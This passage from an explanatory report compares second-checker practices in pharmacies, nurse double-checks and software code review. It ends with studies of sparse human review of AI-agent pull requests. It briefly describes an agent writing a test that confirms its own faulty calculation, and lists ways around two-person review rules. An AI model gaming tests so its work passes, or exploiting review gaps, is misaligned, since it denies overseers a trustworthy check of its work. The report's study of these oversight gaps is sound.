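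At DeKalb Medical, a hospital in Georgia, a doctor ordered 100 mg of amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, after failing to question another doctor's error in the patient's file. The pharmacist missed the error despite an alert. PSQH's *Cutting Overridden Medication Safety Alerts at DeKalb Medical* reports that the pharmacy director told inspectors that pharmacists are inundated with false alarms. This case became public because the patient died. When an alert leads a pharmacist to phone the doctor, it attracts no attention, so cases like this can't show how often alerts work.

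Wachter would remove any alert that people always dismiss, because each unnecessary alert makes them less likely to read the next. But one rule can produce both useless and vital alerts. If the software warns about every dose above the maximum, most warnings may be for doses only a few percent over, and staff will learn to dismiss the warning even when the excess is 38-fold. Sorting alerts by severity is better, and PSNet recommends interrupting people only for the serious ones. For an extreme dose, the software could block the order until the doctor and pharmacist have spoken.

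Progress has been slow. A program in the US veterans' health system that followed these principles achieved only a small reduction in alerts. Developers are also reluctant to remove warnings for fear of liability if a patient is then harmed. The burden of unnecessary alerts falls mostly on the people who have to read them, rather than on developers.

### The difficulty of measuring what pharmacists catch

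A hospital can count the wrong orders its pharmacists sent back, but a detection rate also depends on the ones they missed. Those are harder to count because many do no visible harm and nobody discovers them.

*Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations* examined whether pharmacists make more mistakes when they verify more orders per shift, using one year of voluntary error reports from a hospital. These reports could understate the effect of workload, because staff on an overloaded shift may make more mistakes but have less time to report them. Averaging workload over a shift can also obscure a very busy half hour.

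A pharmacist who verified 400 orders in an eight-hour shift would have an average of 72 seconds for each, assuming no breaks or telephone calls. That is enough time to check that a dose is within the usual range, but probably not to read the patient's recent blood tests and consider whether the usual range applies.

Seeded tests like the Pennsylvania one would avoid the problem, but they are riskier with working pharmacists than with software, because a planted order could reach a real patient.

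### Pharmacists and wrong advice from AI

Pharmacists also verify the finished product by comparing the pills in a bottle with the label. Error rates at this stage can exceed 1%, according to *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, and recent image-recognition models identify pills with more than 98% accuracy. Most of such a model's warnings could still be false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 bottles contain the wrong pills and the model is right 98% of the time about both good and bad bottles. It flags 98 bad bottles and 198 good ones, so about two out of three warnings are wrong. It passes the other two bad bottles, where the pharmacist's own check matters most.

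Researchers have begun to test how pharmacists use such advice. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, each participant verified 200 medicines, half with AI help, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. One version of the AI showed only its assessment of whether the pill's imprint, color, shape and score line matched. Another also showed its uncertainty.

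A randomized trial, *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, used a mock verification task to compare AI advice that gave only a verdict with advice that showed the AI's uncertainty. Pharmacists took longer with verdict-only advice than they did without AI. Those who saw the AI's uncertainty were the quickest, except when the AI wrongly advised them to reject a correct medicine.

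*The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) studied 30 pharmacists' trust in automated verification. When the AI wrongly rejects a medicine, the pharmacist loses time rechecking it. A wrong approval is more dangerous, and pharmacists who saw the AI's uncertainty were still faster in those cases. This doesn't prove they were careless, because they may simply have found the pills easy to tell apart. A pharmacist can also trust a tool and still catch its mistakes, so hospitals deciding whether to buy one should ask what share of wrong medicines pharmacists pass after the AI has approved them.

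*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that measures the danger more clearly. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. They all had the image and the training to read it, so the drop shows how much a wrong suggestion can reduce the accuracy of a check when the checker sees it first.

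Rating a mammogram is more subjective than matching a pill to a picture, so pharmacists might resist bad advice better. But the radiologists received wrong advice in nearly a third of the later cases. A pharmacist whose AI is wrong once in 50 cases will have fewer chances to learn to doubt it.

Some hospitals use AI earlier in the process, to decide which orders a pharmacist should look at first. *When Silence Signals Safety*, an editorial, warns that staff may come to take the absence of a warning as confirmation that an order is correct. If the system hides alerts it judges unimportant, it gives some orders a standing permission that no person has granted individually. Hiding those alerts would relieve a pharmacist who gets thousands a day, and could well be safer overall, but only if someone regularly reviews a sample of the orders the system let through. There is little evidence of actual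 harm. *The Risks to Patients Associated with Using Artificial Intelligence Tools* reviewed 1,733 papers on AI in pharmacy and found that 265 discussed risks to patients, all theoretical or potential.

### Watching 5,140 doses in Sydney

The most detailed evidence on bedside checks comes from a children's hospital in Sydney. Over 22 weeks in 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. They recorded each drug, dose and route, and how any second nurse checked them. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared these records with the patients' charts to find errors.

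Hospital policy required an independent check for most drugs. The nurses were not supposed to tell each other anything about the medicine before or during the check, and a flow chart set out each nurse's role. If either nurse shared a detail at any step, the observers counted the check as primed. For the 3,563 doses with a mandatory double-check, they recorded:

| Type of check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
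| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The nurses nearly always involved a second person, but almost never in the way the policy required. An audit that only counted signatures would therefore have found excellent compliance. The nurses knew observers were watching, so ordinary practice may have been worse.

For mandatory double-checks, the odds ratio for errors was 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.21. A ratio below 1 means errors were less likely with a double-check, so the data are consistent with anything from a useful reduction to a modest increase. The raw rates were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. The severity of the errors didn't differ significantly either.

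Another 1,577 doses didn't require a check by a second nurse, but nurses asked for one anyway for 416 of them. The odds ratio for error with a voluntary check was 0.71 (interval 0.54 to 0.95). There were 29 errors per 100 doses with a voluntary check and 37 without, mostly because there were fewer wrong-dose errors. Only seven of the voluntary checks were independent, so independence can't explain the better result.

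Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, not counting the time to find that nurse. Across the hospital, this came to about 133 nurse-hours a day, which cost roughly A$2.7 million a year. If voluntary checks do prevent eight errors per 100 doses, preventing each error takes about 80 minutes of a nurse's time, which seems worthwhile for dangerous errors but not for trivial ones.

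### Why these figures don't settle the cause

The nurses in Sydney decided when to ask for a voluntary check, so the checked doses may have differed from the others in ways that also affected errors. Nurses were more likely to ask when they weren't multitasking, and a nurse who isn't multitasking may make fewer mistakes whether or not a colleague checks the dose. The analysis adjusted for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and working conditions, but observers could not record how careful a nurse felt that day.

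Bias could also make double-checking look less effective than it is. Nurses probably ask for help when a dose looks difficult, so the checked doses would be more prone to error to begin with. When a check was mandatory, nurses may have skipped it mainly for simple doses, which would make the unchecked doses look safer. The comparison also had only 231 of these unchecked doses.

*Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey of 89 units, found that units double-checking the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. But units with no double-check did not clearly report frequent errors more often than units that checked everything. Checking some drugs is unlikely to be more dangerous than checking none. Units may have introduced targeted checks because they had already noticed many errors,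 or units that think hard about risk may report more of their errors.

Measured error rates also depend on what counts as an error. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The Sydney rate for mandatory checks was more than 200 times as high. The Sydney reviewer counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except for timing. If a ward habitually departs from policy in some small way, both nurses will probably share the habit, and the second will see nothing to correct.

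The Sydney definition also mostly treated the doctor's order as correct, so a nurse who gave 38½ pills exactly as ordered might not have counted as making an administration error. Studies of bedside checks therefore can't show how often a second nurse would catch a doctor's or pharmacist's mistake.

### Trials with planted errors

Researchers can avoid the problem of self-selection by planting errors in a simulation and deciding at random who double-checks. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) did this with 43 pairs of nurses from emergency and intensive care. Seven of the 21 pairs told to double-check identified errors (33%), compared with two of the 22 pairs told to single-check (9%). The difference in percentages is large, but the gap is only five pairs. By a standard exact test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this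 uneven about 7% of the time.

Four pairs in the single-check group double-checked anyway, which may have narrowed the difference. Most pairs in both groups missed the errors. In some double-checking pairs, the first nurse raised a concern and the second wrongly reassured the first or hurried them along. A second person can therefore remove a doubt that might have stopped the error.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces these errors. Of the three good-quality studies, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link and one measured only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 examined whether double-checking affected patient harm. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they separated independent checks from primed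 ones, so the rest may have tested a mixture of the two.

A larger trial published in March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, tested independence directly. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through 41 two-hour simulations. Each pair used both single checks and independent double-checks, in random order, on sets of medicines with planted errors. There were 640 opportunities to find an error. The table compares the detection rates with those predicted by the formula for two independent people, assuming both members of a pair would do equally well alone.

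| Nurses | Single check | Two independent people, by the formula | Independent double-check in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 89% | 78% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63% | 86% | 82% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73% | 93% | 67% |

Overall, adding a second nurse produced about half the gain the formula predicts. Experienced nurses achieved most of the predicted gain. Nurses with less than five years' experience showed no gain, and their apparent decline was small enough to be chance. There were signs of social loafing, particularly in this less experienced group, whose detection rate was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. An independent double-check also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

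Double-checks have performed worse in less orderly simulations. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, observers recorded 29 errors that nurses could still have stopped when they double-checked, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had discussed the incorrect step without recognizing it as wrong, so they needed more knowledge or time, which a stricter instruction to check would not have provided. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, another exercise with planted errors, participants typically completed only one of the seven double-check items.

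### Fitting the results together

The trials and the Sydney study measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. The trials counted how many planted errors nurses found, and a competent nurse could recognize each of them. The Sydney study counted the errors that remained after the check, including ones that both nurses may have regarded as normal practice. If most errors are habits of this kind, a check could catch a good share of the recognizable errors and still make little difference to the total.

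The checks also differed, because the 2026 trial created conditions for independent checking that the Sydney wards achieved for only 1% of mandatory doses. The trial suggests that two experienced nurses who actually work separately will find more errors, but the Sydney result suggests that a written policy won't make nurses work separately. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, identifies the main obstacles as interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. More training might change that belief, but wards would still need enough staff to provide a second nurse.

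The good result for voluntary checks is harder to explain. Sydney nurses with less than two years' experience were especially likely to request them, yet the less experienced nurses in the 2026 trial gained nothing from a second checker. A nurse who asks for help may have a specific doubt, so the colleague concentrates on one question, such as whether the decimal point is in the right place. The trial procedure required a check whether or not anyone was unsure. Alternatively, voluntary checks may not have caused the improvement, because nurses who had time to ask for one may also have had time to be careful.

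If doubt is what makes a second check effective, hospitals should make it easier to ask for a second opinion and require fewer routine checks. The nurse at UCSF had this kind of doubt but no colleague who was easy to ask. A cancer center in Singapore stopped requiring double-checks after staff complained that the checks had become a "ritualistic chant". It recorded about four errors a year afterwards, compared with six to eight before, but these counts come from incident reports, and staff may have reported fewer of the errors that occurred.

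The evidence does not justify abolishing mandatory checks everywhere. Voluntary checks depend on someone feeling unsure, and some of the most dangerous mistakes feel routine, such as typing 160 into the wrong field. For a few drugs where a tenfold error can kill, a hospital could still require an independent check and give the second nurse the patient's weight and the order, but not the first nurse's calculation. The Sydney researchers called for a large randomized trial on real wards. Errors are common enough for such a trial to detect a change in their number fairly quickly, but serious harm is much rarer, so detecting a drop in injuries or deaths would require far more patients.

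## Code review among programmers

Few second approvers work in better conditions than a programmer reviewing a colleague's change, who can read all of it, run it, and reply later. A nurse checking a colleague's dose, by contrast, has a few minutes at a busy bedside, and nobody can take the medicine back once the patient has swallowed it. Review software also records every comment, so researchers know a good deal about what code reviewers do.

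### How a team makes review compulsory

A software team keeps its code in a repository, which stores every past version. The repository can hold several lines of work at once, called branches. One branch, usually named main, holds the code that the team releases. To change main, a programmer copies it to a new branch, edits the copy and opens a pull request. Colleagues then see a diff, which shows the lines that the change would add and remove.

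Unless the team sets a rule against it, anyone with write access can skip review and put a change straight into main. *About protected branches*, a page in the manual for the code-hosting site GitHub, explains how to prevent this. An administrator makes main a protected branch and sets how many approving reviews a pull request needs, and the site then blocks any change that lacks them. The administrator can also require approval from a code owner, someone the team has made responsible for the files in question. This differs from a bank's approval limits, which depend on the size of a payment.

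As in a bank, programmers cannot approve their own work. They could get around this by having a harmless change approved and then adding something else before merging it. One GitHub setting cancels existing approvals whenever the content of the change is altered. A milder one keeps them but requires approval from someone other than the person who made the latest edit. GitHub's manual recommends cancelling approvals if a team fears that someone will hijack an approved pull request.

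A team can easily leave gaps in this protection. Administrators are exempt by default. If a reviewer asks for changes and then becomes unavailable, anyone with write access can dismiss the objection. GitHub's *Require pull requests without requiring reviews* (2021) introduced an option to require a pull request for every change without requiring anyone to review it. This suits teams that only want to track changes or run automated tests, but a long history of merged pull requests therefore doesn't prove that a second person looked at the code.

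### The attacker that two-party review is meant to stop

Software users may want evidence that code was reviewed, and SLSA, an industry standard for protecting software from tampering, gives teams a way to provide it. Version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) announced in November 2025, added rules on writing and reviewing source code. SLSA's *Source* arranges these rules in four levels, and only Level 4, the highest, requires two-party review.

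At Level 4, two "trusted persons" must agree to every change to a protected branch. The standard defines a trusted person as a human the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes. A change written by one trusted person needs review by another, and a change written by anyone else needs review by two. Each approval covers only the final version of a change, and only the branch for which the reviewer gave it. The software must also show reviewers clearly what the code will look like if they accept the change.

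The attacker in SLSA's threat model wants to add unofficial behavior to the code without anyone noticing. Level 4 mainly defends against an insider who acts alone. In an example from SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, a contractor with access to the code of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, added a change that redirected cryptocurrency to the contractor, and a second reviewer could have caught the change.

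The SLSA specification also lists ways to get around a two-person rule. One person may use a second account to approve their own submission. A team that exempts documentation from review may let in a malicious program disguised as a help file. An attacker may hide a message in an image that reviewers see only as unreadable data. The specification offers a remedy for each, such as displaying the image itself in the last case.

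SLSA offers much less protection against failures of the reviewer's judgment or honesty. According to the specification, it does not currently address collusion between two trusted people, malicious code that looks harmless, or a reviewer who approves without reading. For collusion, the specification suggests adding reviewers or using more senior ones, but warns of diminishing returns. Like NIST's dual authorization, Level 4 shows that two people agreed to a change, but it also requires that they could see what they were agreeing to.

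The standard is also inconsistent about automated makers. Its requirements let an organization permanently exempt from review a "trusted robot" such as Dependabot, a program that proposes updates to the outside packages a project uses. Its list of threats recommends two-person review even for robots, because anyone who takes over an exempt robot can submit whatever they like. That advice seems safer, and it matters more now that AI agents write pull requests.

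A two-party rule also assumes that the organization has chosen its trusted people well. The 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, an open-source compression library, came from a developer using the name Jia Tan, who had become an active contributor and gained a maintainer's trust and rights. According to ReversingLabs, several presumably fake accounts had meanwhile pressed the longtime maintainer, Lasse Collin, to let Jia Tan contribute code. A 2024 draft of SLSA classed the attack as a case of a reputable organization deliberately producing malicious code, a threat the standard cannot directly prevent. A compulsory second review would have helped only if the project had another maintainer with the time and skill to study Jia Tan's changes, and a small volunteer project may not have one.

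### What reviewers comment on

Most reviewers work with honest colleagues and look for mistakes, or at least expect to. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, compared what people at Microsoft wanted from review with what they got. The researchers watched and interviewed 17 developers, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject.

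Finding defects was the programmers' most common main reason for reviewing code, ranked first by 44%. Another 39% ranked code improvement first, meaning making code more readable or consistent without changing its behavior. But of the 570 review comments, 29% concerned code improvement and only 14% concerned defects. Most of the defects were small logic errors, such as an unusual case that the code's author had forgotten, and only five comments were about security.

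These percentages show what reviewers discussed, not what share of the bugs they caught. A reviewer who found every bug in a nearly perfect change might still comment mostly on style. The sample also covered only discussions with at least two comments, so it left out any bug that a reviewer pointed out and the author fixed without replying. But the interviews suggest that reviewers did miss problems. A senior developer described colleagues who commented on formatting and overlooked security problems in the same code.

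Bacchelli and Bird attribute this to reviewers often not understanding the change well enough. Programmers rated finding defects as the task that needed the most understanding, and 91% said that unfamiliar files took longer to review. Reviewers who knew the files gave more detailed comments and found subtler problems. A reviewer can notice a badly named variable without knowing the code well, but has to know what a calculation is for to see that it is wrong. This is a good argument for having code owners review changes, although an owner who works closely with the author may share the author's assumptions.

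Google's code reviews are smaller and quicker than those measured at some other companies. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, analyzed about 9 million changes from 2014 to 2016, interviewed 12 employees and surveyed 44. The median change altered 24 lines, compared with 44 at the chip maker AMD and 263 at the telecoms company Lucent in earlier research. Half the reviews finished in under four hours, while the medians for three Microsoft projects ranged from about 15 to 20 hours. Fewer than a quarter of changes had more than one reviewer, and most received no comment beyond the approval.

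An approval without comments could be a formality, or the reviewer could have read 24 good lines and had nothing to add. Time records suggest that reviewers read carefully, at least on average. Developers spent 3.2 hours a week on reviews, and more than 25,000 of them handled about 20,000 changes each workday, or roughly 48 minutes per change. That figure may be too high, because the software counted pauses of up to ten minutes as reviewing. As an average, it also doesn't show how review time differs between a one-line edit and a new feature.

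Google's reviewers also get help from automated checks that comment on the code. Anyone who finds an automated comment unhelpful can click "Not useful", and Google fixes or disables checks that collect many such clicks. Hospitals have had less success in removing useless drug alerts, but removing a style warning by mistake is much less likely to hurt anyone than removing a drug alert, so Google can experiment more safely.

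### Experiments with planted vulnerabilities

Planted errors give a better measure of what reviewers miss. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them working in software, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' vacations. The code contained one of two vulnerabilities, chosen at random, but the instructions didn't mention security.

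One version inserted a user's text directly into a database command, so an attacker could type something that the database would run as part of the command. This flaw, called SQL injection, appears in textbooks. The other version accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could benefit improperly by entering a negative one. Both flaws come from trusting what a user types, and similar checks would prevent both. But 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) found the SQL injection, while only 14 of 66 (21%) found the unchecked number.

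The researchers then warned participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and let those who had missed it look again. This time, 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection found it, as did 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number. The other 60 never found theirs. Some mistook an ordinary bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the vulnerability.

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested a plain request to look for security problems, because a warning that something is definitely wrong is unrealistic. The 150 participants reviewed code that registered users for a website. When a database error occurred, the code wrote the user's password and email address into a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an algorithm that attackers have long known how to break. Some participants also received a checklist.

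| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 items chosen for this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper gives 61% for the last figure, but 28 of 41 is 68%.) Braz and colleagues conclude that the request made reviewers eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The share of vulnerabilities found, across both flaws, rose from 12% to 54%, about four and a half times, which is still a very large effect for one instruction.

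Adding reviewers would take much more labor to get the same result. By the formula for independent checkers, four people without the instruction would match one person with it at finding the weak algorithm. Finding the password in the log would take about 20, though this estimate depends on the single person who found it unprompted. That person worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs. If everyone on a team reads code for style, most additional reviewers from that team will miss the same flaws.

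The checklists made no significant difference, even the short one, which included items pointing to both flaws. Many participants said they lacked the knowledge to recognize the weak algorithm, and a reminder to check the encryption doesn't much help someone who doesn't know that MD5 is broken. Others hadn't thought security was their job. One assumed there would be "some separate security assessment", an assumption that lets responsibility get lost between several checkers.

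The request might work less well as a permanent feature, because a line about security at the top of every pull request could become as easy to ignore as the word "Verify" was in Skitka's flight experiments. Participants in both of Braz's experiments also reviewed unfamiliar code for a project that didn't exist, and more than two-thirds of those who opened the 2022 experiment never finished it. People who had lost interest may have been the most likely to miss the flaws.

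Research on real projects has produced mixed results on whether code review improves security. A 2021 paper by Braz and colleagues cites Thompson and Wagner's study of more than 3,000 open-source projects, which concluded that review reduces security bugs. It also cites research on Chromium, the open-source browser project behind Google Chrome, that contradicted earlier findings that more reviews and reviewers make code more secure. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because teams may assign extra reviewers to code they already consider risky. In Chromium, only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws, close to the figure at Microsoft.

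### Reading, testing and undoing a change

Even so, a code reviewer sees the text that will go into the product and can follow it line by line, whereas the approvers of Citibank's Revlon payment saw only a setting. Some effects of a change depend on code outside the diff, though, and one Microsoft developer said that a small change in an unfamiliar area often required reading much more code than the change itself.

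A reviewer can also run the new code before approving it, whereas nobody can try out a wire transfer or a dose of medicine first. GitHub can block a merge until automated tests pass, which removes many errors without anyone's attention. But tests cover only the situations someone thought of, so the author's own tests would also tend to miss the kind of forgotten cases that reviewers at Microsoft found.

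If a bad change gets through, the team can usually restore the earlier version within minutes. This makes a quick review by one person reasonable for most changes, where a bank might want three reviewers. But restoring the code doesn't return stolen cryptocurrency or undo a password leak, and other people may have copied the faulty version. A team could reasonably use one reviewer for changes to a web page's layout, and ask two to look for vulnerabilities when a change affects payments or passwords.

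### Reviews that find nothing

One of Google's first employees told Sadowski and colleagues that the main purpose of introducing code review was to make developers write code that others could understand, rather than to catch bugs. Review also meant that more than one person would know each part of the code, so the company would lose less when somebody left.

Only two of the 44 developers in Google's survey said that the comments on their latest change had found a bug. At that rate, with 48 minutes of review per change, finding each bug would take about 18 hours. Two answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but if the true figure is close to this, review would be a time-consuming way to catch small slips. Yet all 44 said they found code review valuable overall.

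Programmers also learn from code review. Google's developers had seen many more files than they had edited, because they had also reviewed their colleagues' work. Those who had joined within the past year typically received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues. Sadowski and colleagues think this is because reviewers have fewer questions as they get to know the code, though new employees may also make more mistakes. Review may also improve code before anyone comments on it. A Microsoft manager told Bacchelli and Bird that people write better code when they have to explain it to colleagues, the opposite of the social loafing seen in laboratory pairs.

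In Sah and Stiglitz's model, the only benefit of checking is stopping bad proposals, so checking is wasteful when nearly all proposals are good. Code review also teaches the reviewer about the product. A programmer who reads 1,000 correct changes knows the product much better and can repair it when the author is on vacation, whereas a bank's checker who approves 1,000 correct payments learns little that would help with the next one. Like catching bad changes, this benefit depends on the reviewer reading the code.

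## Human review of code written by AI

The time it took to write code used to limit how much reviewers had to read. AI agents have largely removed that limit. A programmer can describe a task to an agent, which edits the files and opens a pull request, sometimes within minutes, but the colleague who reviews it still has to work out what the change does.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month, and it paid for AI coding tools without limiting how much anyone used them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which doesn't name the company, studied 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January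 2024 to April 2026.

Developers started using AI at different times. The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed constant. The early adopters were already far more productive than the rest, so simply comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated the effect of AI. The size of the effect is still uncertain because developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools.

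The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. He and colleagues attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI, but can't say how much of the remaining increase AI caused. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

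### Twice the load for each reviewer

The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer's load roughly doubled. In the earlier research, Google's reviewers spent about 48 minutes on each change. At that rate, a developer who reviews as many changes as they write would have needed 17 hours a month for reviews in early 2025 and 35 hours in April 2026.

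The company met much of the extra demand with AI reviewers, programs that comment on pull requests automatically.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the rise | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, the number with a human reviewer's comment rose by about two thirds, even though their share fell. The number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, as their share went from 11% to 32%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

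Reviewers seem more likely to have approved AI-written changes without comment because they were short of time than because the changes needed fewer comments. Those who engaged with AI-written code didn't find it easier to deal with. When the researchers compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

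Delays also grew. Among merged changes that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least about 63 hours from first edit to merging before the rise, at least 114 at the worst point, and at least 73 in 2026. The average delay recovered faster because more changes avoided this queue. Late in the period, the company began to let some changes through with an AI review and automatic approval. This standing permission reduced the reviewers' workload by removing human review from those changes.

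### What reverts can and cannot reveal

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly at this company while human review declined. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because reverts should have become more common if reviewers had been letting through many changes that broke the product immediately.

The revert rate is much weaker evidence about faults that take longer to appear. A team reverts a change only after someone notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo it. Code that writes passwords to a log can run for years without visibly failing, and hardly anyone in Braz's experiment found such code without a prompt to look for security problems. AI also makes repairs easier to write, so a team might revert less often even if it had just as many faults.

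The company's bug fixes are harder to interpret. The researchers estimate that at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers opened 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as they would have without AI, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, which might have shown which explanation was right. They found that developers who authored AI-written changes were not disproportionately likely to open a fix in the same repository within the next two weeks, but that test leaves out fixes by colleagues and bugs that took longer to surface.

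The figures also count reverts without matching each one to the change it undid, so they can't show whether unreviewed changes failed more often than reviewed ones. To find out, a company could pay someone to closely examine a random sample of merged changes, including some that no human had reviewed.

### Agent-written changes in public projects

Human review looks even rarer in public repositories. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular projects on GitHub. It found no recorded review for 61% and only AI reviews for another 23%. Humans visibly took part in the remaining 16%.

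These figures overstate the difference from the company, because Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed even if somebody had approved it. At the company, about half of all pull requests were approved without comments.

Public projects also differ from firms, which pay reviewers and can block every merge until a colleague approves it. Many public projects don't require approval, and some have only one active maintainer, who may have prompted the agent and has nobody else to ask for a review. Strangers can also submit changes, and volunteers have no obligation to respond. Requiring review would add approvals to these projects' records, but it wouldn't give volunteers more time to read the code.

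AI authorship itself may explain little of the low figure. In repositories where Duma and colleagues could compare agents' pull requests with people's, humans visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of those written by agents and 30.8% of those written by people.

The 61% figure is also getting old, since it comes from a dataset that *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced in July 2025. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which covers the period from about May 2025, found that agents' pull requests still received review less often than people's. But review coverage of agents' pull requests improved over time, while coverage of people's stayed stable. These results aren't directly comparable with the 61% because the analysis first calculates a rate for each project, so that the largest projects don't dominate.

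Other evidence suggests that human review is least common for the contributors who produce the most code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers. Humans typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted pull requests than of others, by about 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so it seems to come from a few very prolific people. For "fleet operators", contributors who run large numbers of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before the analysis could detect any AI use, to below 30%.

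### The evidence reviewers trust

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about code changes written by people and by AI. Most had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. About 65% initially trusted AI-written changes less, and respondents' answers about what would satisfy them also differed between the two kinds of change.

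| Answer | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 29% | 55% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behavior | 41% | 24% |
| Runs or inspects tests to check difficult logic | 52% | 65% |
| Asks the author, or the person who prompted the AI, to clarify | 71% | 50% |
| Blocks the change if part of it remains uncertain | 19% | 44% |

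Reviewers were more likely to examine the tests for an AI-written change but less likely to accept them as sufficient. This is reasonable if the AI also wrote the tests. If an agent gets the rules for a refund wrong, it can write a faulty calculation and then a test that checks for the same faulty answer. The test will pass, so a reviewer who sees only that result can't tell whether the refund is correct.

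About half the respondents sometimes relied on the author's reasoning when checking difficult logic in a colleague's change. Only 15% would trust an AI's output because its tests passed. Some respondents rewrote part of the logic to see whether they got the same result, which is close to an independent check. More did this for AI-written code than for a colleague's, but still only about a fifth.

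Of the 158 respondents who explained why AI-written changes are harder to approve, 40% mentioned missing knowledge of the project, such as an undocumented business rule, and 29% mentioned code that looks correct but is wrong. Clumsy names and untidy formatting could once suggest to reviewers that a colleague had rushed. An AI can write faulty code as neatly as correct code and describe it just as confidently, so reviewers have to follow the logic.

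These answers describe what people believe they do, but the software company's records show more changes going through without comment. That is hard to reconcile with reviewers blocking anything uncertain. Reviewers may have to read closely before they feel uncertain, which could explain part of the difference. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers judged code labeled as written by a human or by AI. The label had no clear effect on what they accepted, but they accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. Asking a team to keep changes simple may therefore achieve more than asking it to be skeptical of AI.

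### Who pays for the review

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, reports what the same 239 people said about the burden of this work. About 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant.

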